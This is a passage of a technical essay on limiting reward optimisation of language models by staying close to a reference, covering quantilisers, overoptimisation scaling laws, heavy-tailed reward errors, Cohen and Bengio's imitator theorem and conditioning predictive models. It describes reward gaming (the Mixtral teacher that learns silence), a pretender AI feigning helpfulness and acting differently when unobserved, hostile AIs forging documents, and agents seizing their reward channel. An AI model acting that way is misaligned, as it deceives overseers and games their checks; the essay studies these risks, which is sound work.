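Carey tested approximate quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution and a deliberately misleading reward. The quantilisers were small networks trained to copy the best demonstrations. In one task, a car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right, while its real score depended on how quickly it finished. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the misleading reward in all three tasks and got low real scores. The quantilisers scored higher, but they clearly beat plain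 imitation in only one task, a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

With a language model, a developer can approximate a quantiliser by best-of-n sampling, which means sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward. An output can win only if it is among the n samples, so it is at most n times as likely as under the reference model, and the expected hidden cost is at most n times as high. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes from this trade-off that a quantiliser is more dangerous than the underlying model by about as much as it is more powerful. A commenter replied that the right comparison is with an optimiser, which has no such limit.

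### How real quality rises and falls with divergence

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used best-of-n sampling as one of two methods to measure the damage from optimising a faulty reward. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised the proxy reward and tracked how the gold reward changed.

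The gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that value of d, or four times the divergence. With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 samples. At 16 nats the gain is gone, and beyond that the optimised model is worse than the untuned one.

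Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several, which is weak support for any one of them. But they fitted the best-of-n formula to data from up to 1,000 samples, and it still worked when they later tested it with 60,000. They do not expect the reinforcement learning formula to hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

How far a model could safely move depended on the quality of the reward. Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks in gold reward, and so did training them on more comparisons, although fewer than about 2,000 hardly helped. Going over the same comparisons four times did not improve gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The size of the tuned model mattered less than expected, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

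Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a given number of nats doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of risk. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without changing either score.

Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the gold reward at each divergence stayed the same, but training settled at a smaller divergence. They compare the effect to stopping early. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and real improvement. They tested the penalty with only one model size and one proxy size, both 1.2 billion parameters, and they warn that the result could be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm also discourages large steps away from the model's recent versions, which slowed the drift even without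 a penalty.

The result is evidence against the idea that the penalty finds better models at the same distance. It is not evidence against closeness, as is sometimes thought, because stopping early also keeps a model close. A developer can get the same protection by stopping a run at the right moment, but recognising that moment requires a measure of real quality, such as fresh human ratings, because the proxy reward is still rising. Choosing β for the penalty requires similar information.

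*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) confirmed the general shape for DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the logarithm in the formula.

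Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model should move given the number of human comparisons behind its reward. In their theoretical model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to the average gain. A policy that stays within K nats of one that ignores quality satisfies, for any positive t,

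gain ≤ K/t + t · σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ · √(2K). Doubling the gain therefore takes at least four times the divergence, which explains the square root in the earlier curves.

The other limit comes from the data. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, and because the qualities are independent, it carries no information about any other response. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the combined limit is

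gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, divergence beyond about 7.6 nats cannot bring further gain. With a million comparisons, the limit is 9.9 nats. Each tenfold increase in data raises the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The theorem puts an upper limit on the possible gain but does not explain why real quality eventually falls. It also treats responses as unrelated, although reward models are useful because they generalise from one response to similar ones. Still, the close fit suggests that collecting more data of the same kind is a slow way to make large movements away from the pretrained distribution safe.

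### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

The simplest model of a faulty reward is real quality plus random noise. Gao and colleagues worked through a case in which the two are independent and normally distributed. If they have equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy reward is, on average, a real improvement. Real quality then rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but it never falls. The gold reward, which stood in for real quality in their experiments, did fall, so the errors there must have had some other form.

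The formula for the target distribution shows how harmless independent errors can be. Let V be the real quality of an output and X the error in its reward. The factor that tuning applies splits in two:

e^((V + X)/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β)

If V and X are independent among the reference model's outputs, and the average of each factor is finite, the error factor does not affect the distribution of quality. At a given β, good outputs are therefore as likely under the target as they would be with a perfect reward. Some of the divergence comes from favouring outputs whose errors happen to raise their reward, which neither improves nor reduces quality.

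The condition about finite averages fails when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

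The proof relies on a policy that behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with a huge reward error. Suppose one output has a reward inflated by t, and the policy produces it with probability 10/t. The average reward rises by about 10 whatever t is. How much the divergence rises depends on how rare the output was under the reference model. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference probability is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^(−t).

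| Error t | How often the policy uses the output | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks toward zero while the reward gain stays at 10. In the last row, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are the same as before, so average real quality has hardly changed. No positive β discourages this policy, because the penalty is proportional to the divergence, which is close to zero. With the light tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light tails in general, the possible gain in reward goes to zero as the divergence does.

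A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can use an output at most 100 times as often as the trusted distribution does, so it could never reach the factor of a billion that the third row requires under the heavy tail. But heavy tails can still make it useless. Kwa and colleagues also studied selecting outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantiliser does. When errors are independent and suitably heavy-tailed, the selected outputs' average real quality falls back to that of the original distribution as the threshold rises, because almost every output that passes a very high threshold does so because of its error.

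Kwa and colleagues tested whether rewards from two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were light-tailed or heavy-tailed. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, and so light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Because random samples are weak evidence about extreme cases, the team also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards.

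The best sequence Kwa and colleagues found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would put a policy 13.35 nats from the chat model, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03 points. For these reward models and this search, then, rare outputs with enormous rewards were not a threat. Kwa and colleagues could not search all possible sequences, and they measured the reward itself because they had no separate measure of its errors.

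A reward with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which real quality follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have errors with variance 4, while the reward for all other outputs is exact. The average error is zero at every level of quality. Yet as the reward threshold rises, nearly all the outputs that pass it have quality between −1 and 1, because only they can have large positive errors. Their real quality is at most 1 however strict the selection, although the reference model sometimes produces much better outputs.

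Kwa and colleagues think a dependence like this explains the falling curves in the earlier experiments. The features that earn an output a large undeserved reward, such as length or flattery, may also make it worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of human-feedback tuning.

They also stress that their theorem shows only that harmful policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the algorithm. A bounded reward, such as a check that gives 0 or 1, excludes the heavy-tailed case, although a model may still learn to fool the check. Bounding a reward can also do harm. A trading agent's profits have a heavy tail, and if a developer caps their size, the agent loses its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

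### Close to a model of people, far from people

These results assume a trusted starting distribution, but a reference model only imitates the people whose behaviour it learned. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* already raised this problem. A model prompted to write as a good person may write as someone who only believes they are good. If a developer samples many times and keeps the most impressive output, that output might come from the model's imitation of a deceptive AI.

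Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, turned this worry into a theorem. They begin with a property of KL divergence. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two points that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. KL divergence does not. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, a model of that person takes it with probability 0.005, and the tuned agent copies the model exactly:

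KL(person ‖ model) = ln(1/0.995) = 0.005

KL(agent ‖ model) = 0

KL(agent ‖ person) = infinite

The model is an excellent imitation by the standard of pretraining, which minimises the divergence in the first line and hardly penalises a little probability on things nobody does. An agent whose reward favours the action can then increase this probability. If it took the action half the time, its divergence from the model would be only about 2 nats.

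A careful imitator has good reason to leave such probabilities above zero, because it is uncertain what the person would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator, ξ, that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the person's behaviour. It starts by giving each program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs get more weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person.

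For every program that predicts the person well, and any event E that has never happened before, such as the first email to a particular address, there is a longer program that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to maximising reward. Data from before E cannot distinguish the two programs, so their relative weights stay the same until E happens. If the switch takes Δ extra bits, the programs that switch keep at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight.

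An agent can exploit this once E occurs. For any target value v below the highest achievable reward, there is a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d bits

K is the length of the shortest program that computes a given object, U is the reward function, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good plan. The search also needs the number s as an input, which is v multiplied by the probability that ξ gave to the history so far. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so if the switch took 30 bits, the policy would diverge from ξ by at most 21 nats in total, however long the agent kept running.

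The bound has no term for how the person behaves or how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

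Other measures of closeness may protect less well than KL divergence. Under a limit on total variation distance, which depends on absolute differences between probabilities, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person. KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real language model. They used Mixtral, an open base model, to play a student and to serve as the reference for an agent playing a teacher. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive an automatic classifier rated the reply. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

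A fixed penalty was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a good strategy or never learned anything. The team therefore built a network that could not exceed a set divergence over the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and many of these silent exchanges, each worth a reward of 0.5, fitted into one conversation. The agent used much of its permitted divergence on the first few empty replies, after which the base model also gave a high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the same thing happened less reliably.

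GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and usually chose the less optimised teacher. The table shows how often it chose the first teacher in each pair.

| Pair | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, even though the same limit on total divergence then allowed less divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Small per-token figures can therefore be misleading, since a one-time divergence may change everything that follows.

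Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent was further from real teachers than from the base model. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real transcripts shows a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student. Nobody measured that proportion, and the web also contains blank worksheets and broken transcripts, which Mixtral may have been imitating correctly. If so, the failure came from the difference between web text and good teaching, and staying close to web text would not have prevented it.

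The experiment included only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and the team discarded one of the four because its agent had learned too little. It did not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal strategies are simple, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The outcome was also not catastrophic, since the agent only became a rude teacher. But the experiment did demonstrate one important step of the argument, in which an agent diverges from an imitator once to move it into a simple pattern and then follows that pattern with almost no further divergence.

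As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the set of explanations that remain plausible after seeing the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. In this invented example, two explanations of a teacher are equally plausible:

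| | Explains the problem | Says nothing | Changes the subject | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second explanation | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If the correct explanation is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person would. Any policy then diverges at least as much from the imitator as from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. An agent tuned with finite divergence from the imitator could never ignore the student in the example, because one plausible explanation rules out that action. Requests for help become rare over time, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite over an infinite future.

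Nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they would not rely on the group where a catastrophe is possible, because it could miss a plausible explanation. The method also limits how far an agent can surpass people, since it excludes anything a person might never do. Their proposal differs from the argument that imitation without any reward is safe, because their agent still optimises a reward.

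### Repairing the reward or limiting movement

Critics of the penalty object that it limits the harm from a wrong reward without addressing the cause. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that keeping a model near a reference suppresses useful improvements and hides the question of what the model should be optimising. Other researchers have tried to improve the reward with more comparisons or several reward models, but this usually requires more data, models or training. Wang and colleagues instead change how the model uses the existing reward.

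They consider every reward that differs from the learned one by at most some amount δ, added up over all possible replies to a prompt. For each of these rewards, a policy's regret is the gap between what it earns and what the best policy for that reward would earn. Their method chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three replies, this gives:

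| Allowed error δ | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

At δ = 2, a model that always gave C could have a regret of 1, because B might really be worth 3. Giving B a quarter of the time reduces the largest possible regret to 0.75. The method hedges between replies according to their rewards, without using the reference model's probabilities.

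In their experiments, the best version reached a peak gold reward of 1.43 on new prompts, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A more familiar robust method, which maximises the worst possible reward instead of minimising regret, reached 0.79. The gold reward was again a model's score, used in place of human judgment.

This method still depends partly on closeness to the starting model. As δ grows, the ideal policy approaches equal probability for every possible reply, including gibberish, so the method, like MARA, relies on starting training from a fluent model. Wang and colleagues have dropped the penalty on KL divergence from that model, but they still use the divergence to decide how large δ should be. They treat a large divergence as a sign that the reward may be wrong, because a reward model becomes less reliable as outputs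 move away from its training data.

The method also needs an estimate of how wrong the reward could be. A developer who knows roughly where the errors are and how large they are can correct for them and give up less improvement than a general limit on movement would require. Quantilisation is designed for a developer who lacks this knowledge. According to Carey's account of Taylor's theorem, it has the best guaranteed performance when all anyone knows about the hidden part of the goal is that the trusted distribution has a low average cost and that the reward underrates actions by no more than a given amount.

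Some errors in the reward may be impossible to fix. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about agents that act in the world and could take control of whatever delivers their reward. More accurate human judgments would not fix this, because such an agent could get the maximum reward without anyone judging its work favourably. No realistic δ covers such an error. A developer who takes this possibility seriously has reason to keep some limit on movement indefinitely, even if they see no value in closeness itself. By the same argument, the limit should measure distance from what trusted people would do, which a penalty relative to an ordinary pretrained model does not.

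## Tuning as conditioning a predictor

In 2022, Christiano advised capturing what people care about and then optimising it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that if a developer cares about predicting the world well, staying close to existing data is "a very principled thing to do". The KL penalty lets the developer treat feedback as a way to extract one conditional distribution from the predictor.

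Hubinger also doubted that people would ever give reliable feedback on tasks as hard as telling the truth, and he saw staying close to the pretrained distribution as protection against bad feedback. That argument, covered in the previous section, weakens as the reward improves. His argument about prediction doesn't depend on faults in the reward, because in it staying close is part of the task.

On this view, pretraining supplies the predictions and tuning only chooses what to condition them on. A developer who wants medical advice in the style of careful authors should restrict the model to texts by careful authors and leave the relative probabilities of those texts unchanged. If tuning also makes hopeful diagnoses more common among them, it makes the model a worse predictor.

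### Predicting what a camera will show

Hubinger and four co-authors developed the idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They assume that a language model is a predictive model of the world and ask how people could use one safely. They start with a thought experiment about a predictor trained on video from a vault that holds a diamond. The predictor forecasts what the camera will show, so if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the forecast is the same as if nothing had happened.

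A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into web pages, collects and filters the pages, and splits them into tokens. A developer can therefore condition the model only on observations, not on facts. For example, the developer can write a prompt in which a reliable newspaper reports a cure for a disease, but can't condition the model on the cure working.

Conditioning on an observation also changes what the model should infer about the observation's causes. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. These inferences depend on what else the model has learned. Hubinger and his co-authors imagine a text in which he leaves the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer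 that there was an earthquake.

They tested the idea on GPT-3.5, a tuned OpenAI model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. The new condition had selected a document that makes a stronger claim. The output doesn't show whether that document would contain the model's best attempt at a solution.

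*Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, gives a related account of where a model's apparent personalities come from. It compares GPT, which it calls a simulator, to the laws of physics, and the characters in GPT's output, which it calls simulacra, to things that evolve under those laws. On this view, a wrong answer from GPT is the character's failure, just as a failed exam is the student's failure and not a failure of the laws of physics. Another prompt may call up a character that answers correctly.

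A simulator can produce characters with opposite goals in the same story without sharing the goals of either. Janus argues that pretraining gives the model no incentive to acquire goals of its own. Its score depends only on how well it predicts each next token of existing text, so it can't improve that score by steering the text toward something easier to predict.

This argument gives a reason to preserve the predictor, since a reward for whole outputs, unlike pretraining, favours text with the right consequences. But the argument is about what pretraining rewards, and janus leaves open whether a real network develops the matching internal structure. A simulator can also produce a dangerous character, so it still matters what the simulator is conditioned on.

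### Hard and soft conditions

Suppose a model predicts what a local newspaper will report a year from now about a planned clinic. A hard condition keeps only the reports that say the clinic opened. A soft condition gives each report a reward of 2, 1 or 0 for how cheerful it is and multiplies the report's probability by e^reward, as reward tuning with a KL penalty does when β = 1.

| Report | Pretrained model | Hard condition: the clinic opened | Soft condition: cheerfulness |
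|---|---|---|---|
| Opened on time | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Opened late | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Cancelled | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

The hard condition rules out a cancelled clinic and leaves a late opening 2.5 times as likely as one on time. The soft condition makes opening on time slightly more likely than opening late, although there is no new information about the clinic.

The soft column can still correctly predict something other than what will happen to the clinic. Subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the column unchanged and turns e^reward into 1, 0.37 and 0.14. If those were the chances that an editor would pick each report for a page of good news, the column would correctly predict what that page will say. It would mislead a reader who took it as a forecast for the clinic. The hard column would mislead that reader too, because it describes how clinics open when they do, not whether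 this one will.

The penalty guarantees only that tuning conditions the pretrained distribution on something. The reward determines what that is, so a developer who wants a forecast has to choose a reward that doesn't depend on which outcome people prefer.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues explain in *Interactions with other approaches* that a reward is easy to interpret when it depends on a yes-or-no property. For example, a reward of 1 when a cat appears in a picture and 0 otherwise corresponds to the condition that the picture contains a cat, but a reward for beauty has no such clear meaning. They suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some yes-or-no property, then using the logarithm of their answer as the reward, as in the earlier example of inoffensive text.

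If no such reward is available, they recommend at least a bounded one, which limits how far tuning can override the predictor. The limit is loose when β is small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, tuning can multiply the odds of one output over another by about 22,000, which is enough to override most forecasts.

### One reward, several conditions

Even a clear reward may fit more than one condition. A developer who rewards helpful answers might hope to select the condition "this is a very helpful AI". Hubinger and colleagues point out that the same feedback also fits "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" and "the following text is helpful". The beauty reward could likewise select a more beautiful world, pictures that suit one rater's taste, or a photographer trying to please the rater.

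By Bayes' rule, feedback can't shift the odds between two characters that give the same answers in training. If the pretrained model favours the sincere helper over the pretender by 9 to 1, and both write the same answers to every training question, the odds stay at 9 to 1 after any number of questions. The pretender would behave differently only in situations that training didn't cover, such as when it has a chance to act unobserved.

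Conditioning on approved answers shifts the odds toward the pretender if raters approve its answers more often than the sincere helper's. If they approve 90% of the pretender's answers and 80% of the sincere helper's, each approved answer multiplies the odds in the pretender's favour by 0.9/0.8. After 20 approved answers, the two are about equally likely. After 100, the odds are about 14,500 to 1 in favour of the pretender.

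Staying close to the pretrained model helps here only to the extent that the model's initial odds already favour the sincere helper over the pretender. A strong penalty limits how far feedback can shift those odds in either direction, whether toward the pretender or, with better feedback, toward the sincere helper. To separate the two, a developer needs situations in which they behave differently, not more of the same ratings.

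### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and his co-authors worry most that, as AI systems improve, asking a predictor for excellent work will increasingly lead it to predict an AI's work. This problem arises even when the condition is unambiguous and the predictor works perfectly. Their example is conditioning on an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely players were two outstanding people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer.

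They saw a small sign of this in GPT-3.5. After writing an article about the future of AI, the model added that "an AI writer" had written it. They note that tuning might have taught the model to describe itself as an AI, which makes the example hard to interpret.

A predicted AI might also have harmful aims. For example, a model might be conditioned on a complete solution to the alignment problem appearing within a year. People might have produced the solution, or a hostile AI might have published a fake one to manipulate its readers. A good predictor has to weigh both explanations. In this invented example, the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the existence of a hostile AI that could fake any document.

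| Requested document | Chance that people would produce it | Share of predictions that come from the hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| A useful new result | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| A major advance | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| A complete solution | 1 in a million | 99% |

This matters even if the model isn't superintelligent, because a mediocre imitation of a manipulative AI could still do harm. Developers can't remove the danger by improving the predictor, because its probabilities in the table are already assumed to be right. Keeping tuning closer to an exact conditional wouldn't remove it either.

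*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers several possible solutions, such as adding a condition that makes advanced AI less likely. The condition could be a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, or even a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. This reduces the chance that someone builds a hostile AI later, but not the 1 in 10,000 chance that one already exists. The disaster is also improbable, which makes the human explanation even less likely.

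Training only on older data would lower the starting probability that an AI wrote the text, but the model would lose whatever people have learned since. A developer could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would never predict any, but a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. Splitting the work into many modest requests keeps each one plausible, as long as nobody feeds the results back in as conditions. Together, the results could look like a year of research that appeared overnight, which is much less likely than the same research spread over a year.

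Hubinger and his co-authors conclude that conditioning can't safely elicit work beyond what some conceivable group of people could produce. They also admit that predicting the future is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist, but dangerous if they are likely to. Without a remedy, the method works mainly in worlds that would have been safe anyway.

KL divergence roughly measures how unusual a request is. Imposing a hard condition that the pretrained model meets with probability p produces a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, as a quantiliser's cut does, so a condition met by one text in a million produces 13.8 nats. At 100 nats, near the top of the usual range in Anthropic's early experiments, the condition would have a probability of about 1 in 10^43. Most of that improbability may come from harmless choices of tone and format, so a large divergence does not by itself mean that the model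 is predicting a hostile AI. A limit on divergence is a crude safeguard because it restricts unusual formatting as strictly as it restricts requests that only an AI could fulfil.

### Is a tuned model still a conditional?

All this assumes that a tuned model is still a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this assumption the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis and describes it as plausible but uncertain. The alternative is that tuning turns the model into an agent that pursues reward and is no longer a predictor.

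Hubinger and his co-authors describe two ways tuning could turn a predictor into a system that pursues a goal. To predict what people write, a model needs machinery for planning, because people plan. Tuning for helpfulness could keep that machinery, connect it directly to the model's own output and discard the rest of the predictor. The second way depends on how much the network has to store. A prompt supplies a condition without using any parameters, but a tuned model must store the condition in its parameters. If the condition is complicated, a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward might take up less space.

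Mixing pretraining text into the tuning, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, should make the first route less likely, because the model still has to predict ordinary text. A KL penalty may also help, though Gao and colleagues had found that it brought no more real improvement than stopping early. Hubinger and colleagues reply that their hypothesis is about how a model behaves in new situations, which scores on the training task don't measure. They think early stopping may work about as well as a penalty, though the proof that tuning approaches a Bayesian update doesn't cover early stopping.

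Since almost any tuned model is the exact posterior for some reward, the hypothesis has content only if someone can state the condition without first looking at the tuned model's probabilities. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes tests that would help, without reporting results for them:

- Look for a prompt that makes the pretrained model behave like the tuned one. If such a prompt always exists, tuning has added little more than a condition.
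- Check how much further training it takes to restore a prediction skill that tuning suppressed. If a little is enough, the predictor is probably still there.
- Measure signs of goal-directed behaviour as tuning continues, and see whether they depend on the particular reward. If a random or reversed reward produces them too, they come from the tuning process itself.

By definition, conditioning should also preserve the relative probabilities of outputs that meet the condition equally well. The runs in which GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on 2, though it originally gave 1 a higher probability, do not meet this requirement.

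Hubinger and colleagues accept that this kind of collapse departs from exact conditioning and may be a sign of other departures. They also see an advantage in it, because a pretrained model gives some probability to text that nobody would write, and a narrower model may keep more reliably to what people would say. But this defence of tuned models is incompatible with the claim that tuning leaves the predictions unchanged.

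### Calibration before and after tuning

Calibration, the match between the probabilities a model gives its answers and how often they are right, offers a more measurable test. If tuning only conditioned the model on something unrelated to the content of its answers, such as a polite tone, calibration should be preserved.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after tuning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the tuned model was much less so. This counts against the idea that tuning changed only the model's tone. However, it is one measurement on one model, and it doesn't show which stage of tuning made the calibration worse.

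Poor calibration also doesn't prove that a model has stopped being a conditional. Take a set of questions that the model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. The pretrained model gives exactly these probabilities. A developer then tunes it by one of these methods:

| Method | Probability of A after tuning | How often A is right |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on a polite tone | 60% | 60% |
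| Draw one answer per question and train on the correct ones | 69% | 60% |
| Redraw each question until the answer is correct, then train on the results | 60% | 60% |
| Reward correct answers, with β = 0.1 | 92% | 60% |

The second method keeps A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so A makes up 69% of the kept answers. This makes the model overconfident, even though it is exact conditioning on being correct. The third method avoids this by drawing until each question contributes one correct answer. In the last row, A earns an average reward of 0.6 and B earns 0.4. This gap multiplies the original odds of A over B, 1.5 to 1, by e^2, which gives 11 to 1.

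A fair test therefore requires stating the condition first, working out how it should change the probabilities, and comparing the result with the tuned model's probabilities. A drop in calibration alone shows only that the condition favoured some answers over others. The drop also matters less if the tuned model's answers express uncertainty in words.

### Predicting what people write and predicting what is true

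Good calibration on exam questions doesn't answer a deeper objection, which is that predicting text is different from predicting the truth. The two nearly coincide for published exam questions, which mostly come with correct answers, but not for many other subjects. *Simulators* makes this point against treating GPT as an oracle. GPT's training makes it realistic rather than correct, and a realistic imitation of people includes their mistakes.

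Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training data, that shows only that somebody wrote it. A model with perfectly calibrated probabilities for what people would say can still reproduce their errors and deceptions. Prompting it to be honest doesn't solve the problem, because in human writing a promise to tell the truth sometimes comes before a lie.

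Bengio and Cohen see imitation as both unreliable and dangerous. People have goals, including self-preservation, and sometimes deceive others to achieve them. A model that imitates people may reproduce these goals in situations its developers did not foresee. But they also reject reward maximisation, for reasons similar to those behind their earlier theorem about agents that exploit an imitator's uncertainty.

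*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why rewarding true answers may not make a model honest. A truthful answer is true, while an honest one reports what the speaker believes. Someone who thinks a bridge is unsafe but calls it safe is truthful without being honest if the bridge is in fact safe. A capable agent that knows enough about its environment is truthful whenever it is honest, but not necessarily honest whenever it is truthful. A model rewarded for true answers could learn to say whatever the people checking them would accept, which looks the same as honesty on questions they can check well.

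Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a third option called Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to calculate the probability that a statement is true. The system would treat a person's claim as something to explain, and it would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research or to check the actions that an AI agent proposes.

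*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states the proposal more formally. Before training, software would rewrite each source as a record of who said what, where and when. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter the data as facts. The system would then have to consider the truth of each recorded claim as one possible explanation of why someone made it.

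Suppose 900 web pages repeat a claim and one denies it. An imitator will usually repeat the claim. A system that explains the pages has to estimate how many would repeat the claim if it were a popular myth. If that number is also 900, the pages are no evidence either way. A single measurement that is 20 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true would then reduce the claim's probability from 50% to about 5%.

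The training also excludes any signal that depends on what happens after people read the system's predictions. The system may predict the effects of its own answers, but developers must not use those effects to train it or to choose between versions of it. This resembles the property that janus saw in pretraining, but here it is an explicit requirement.

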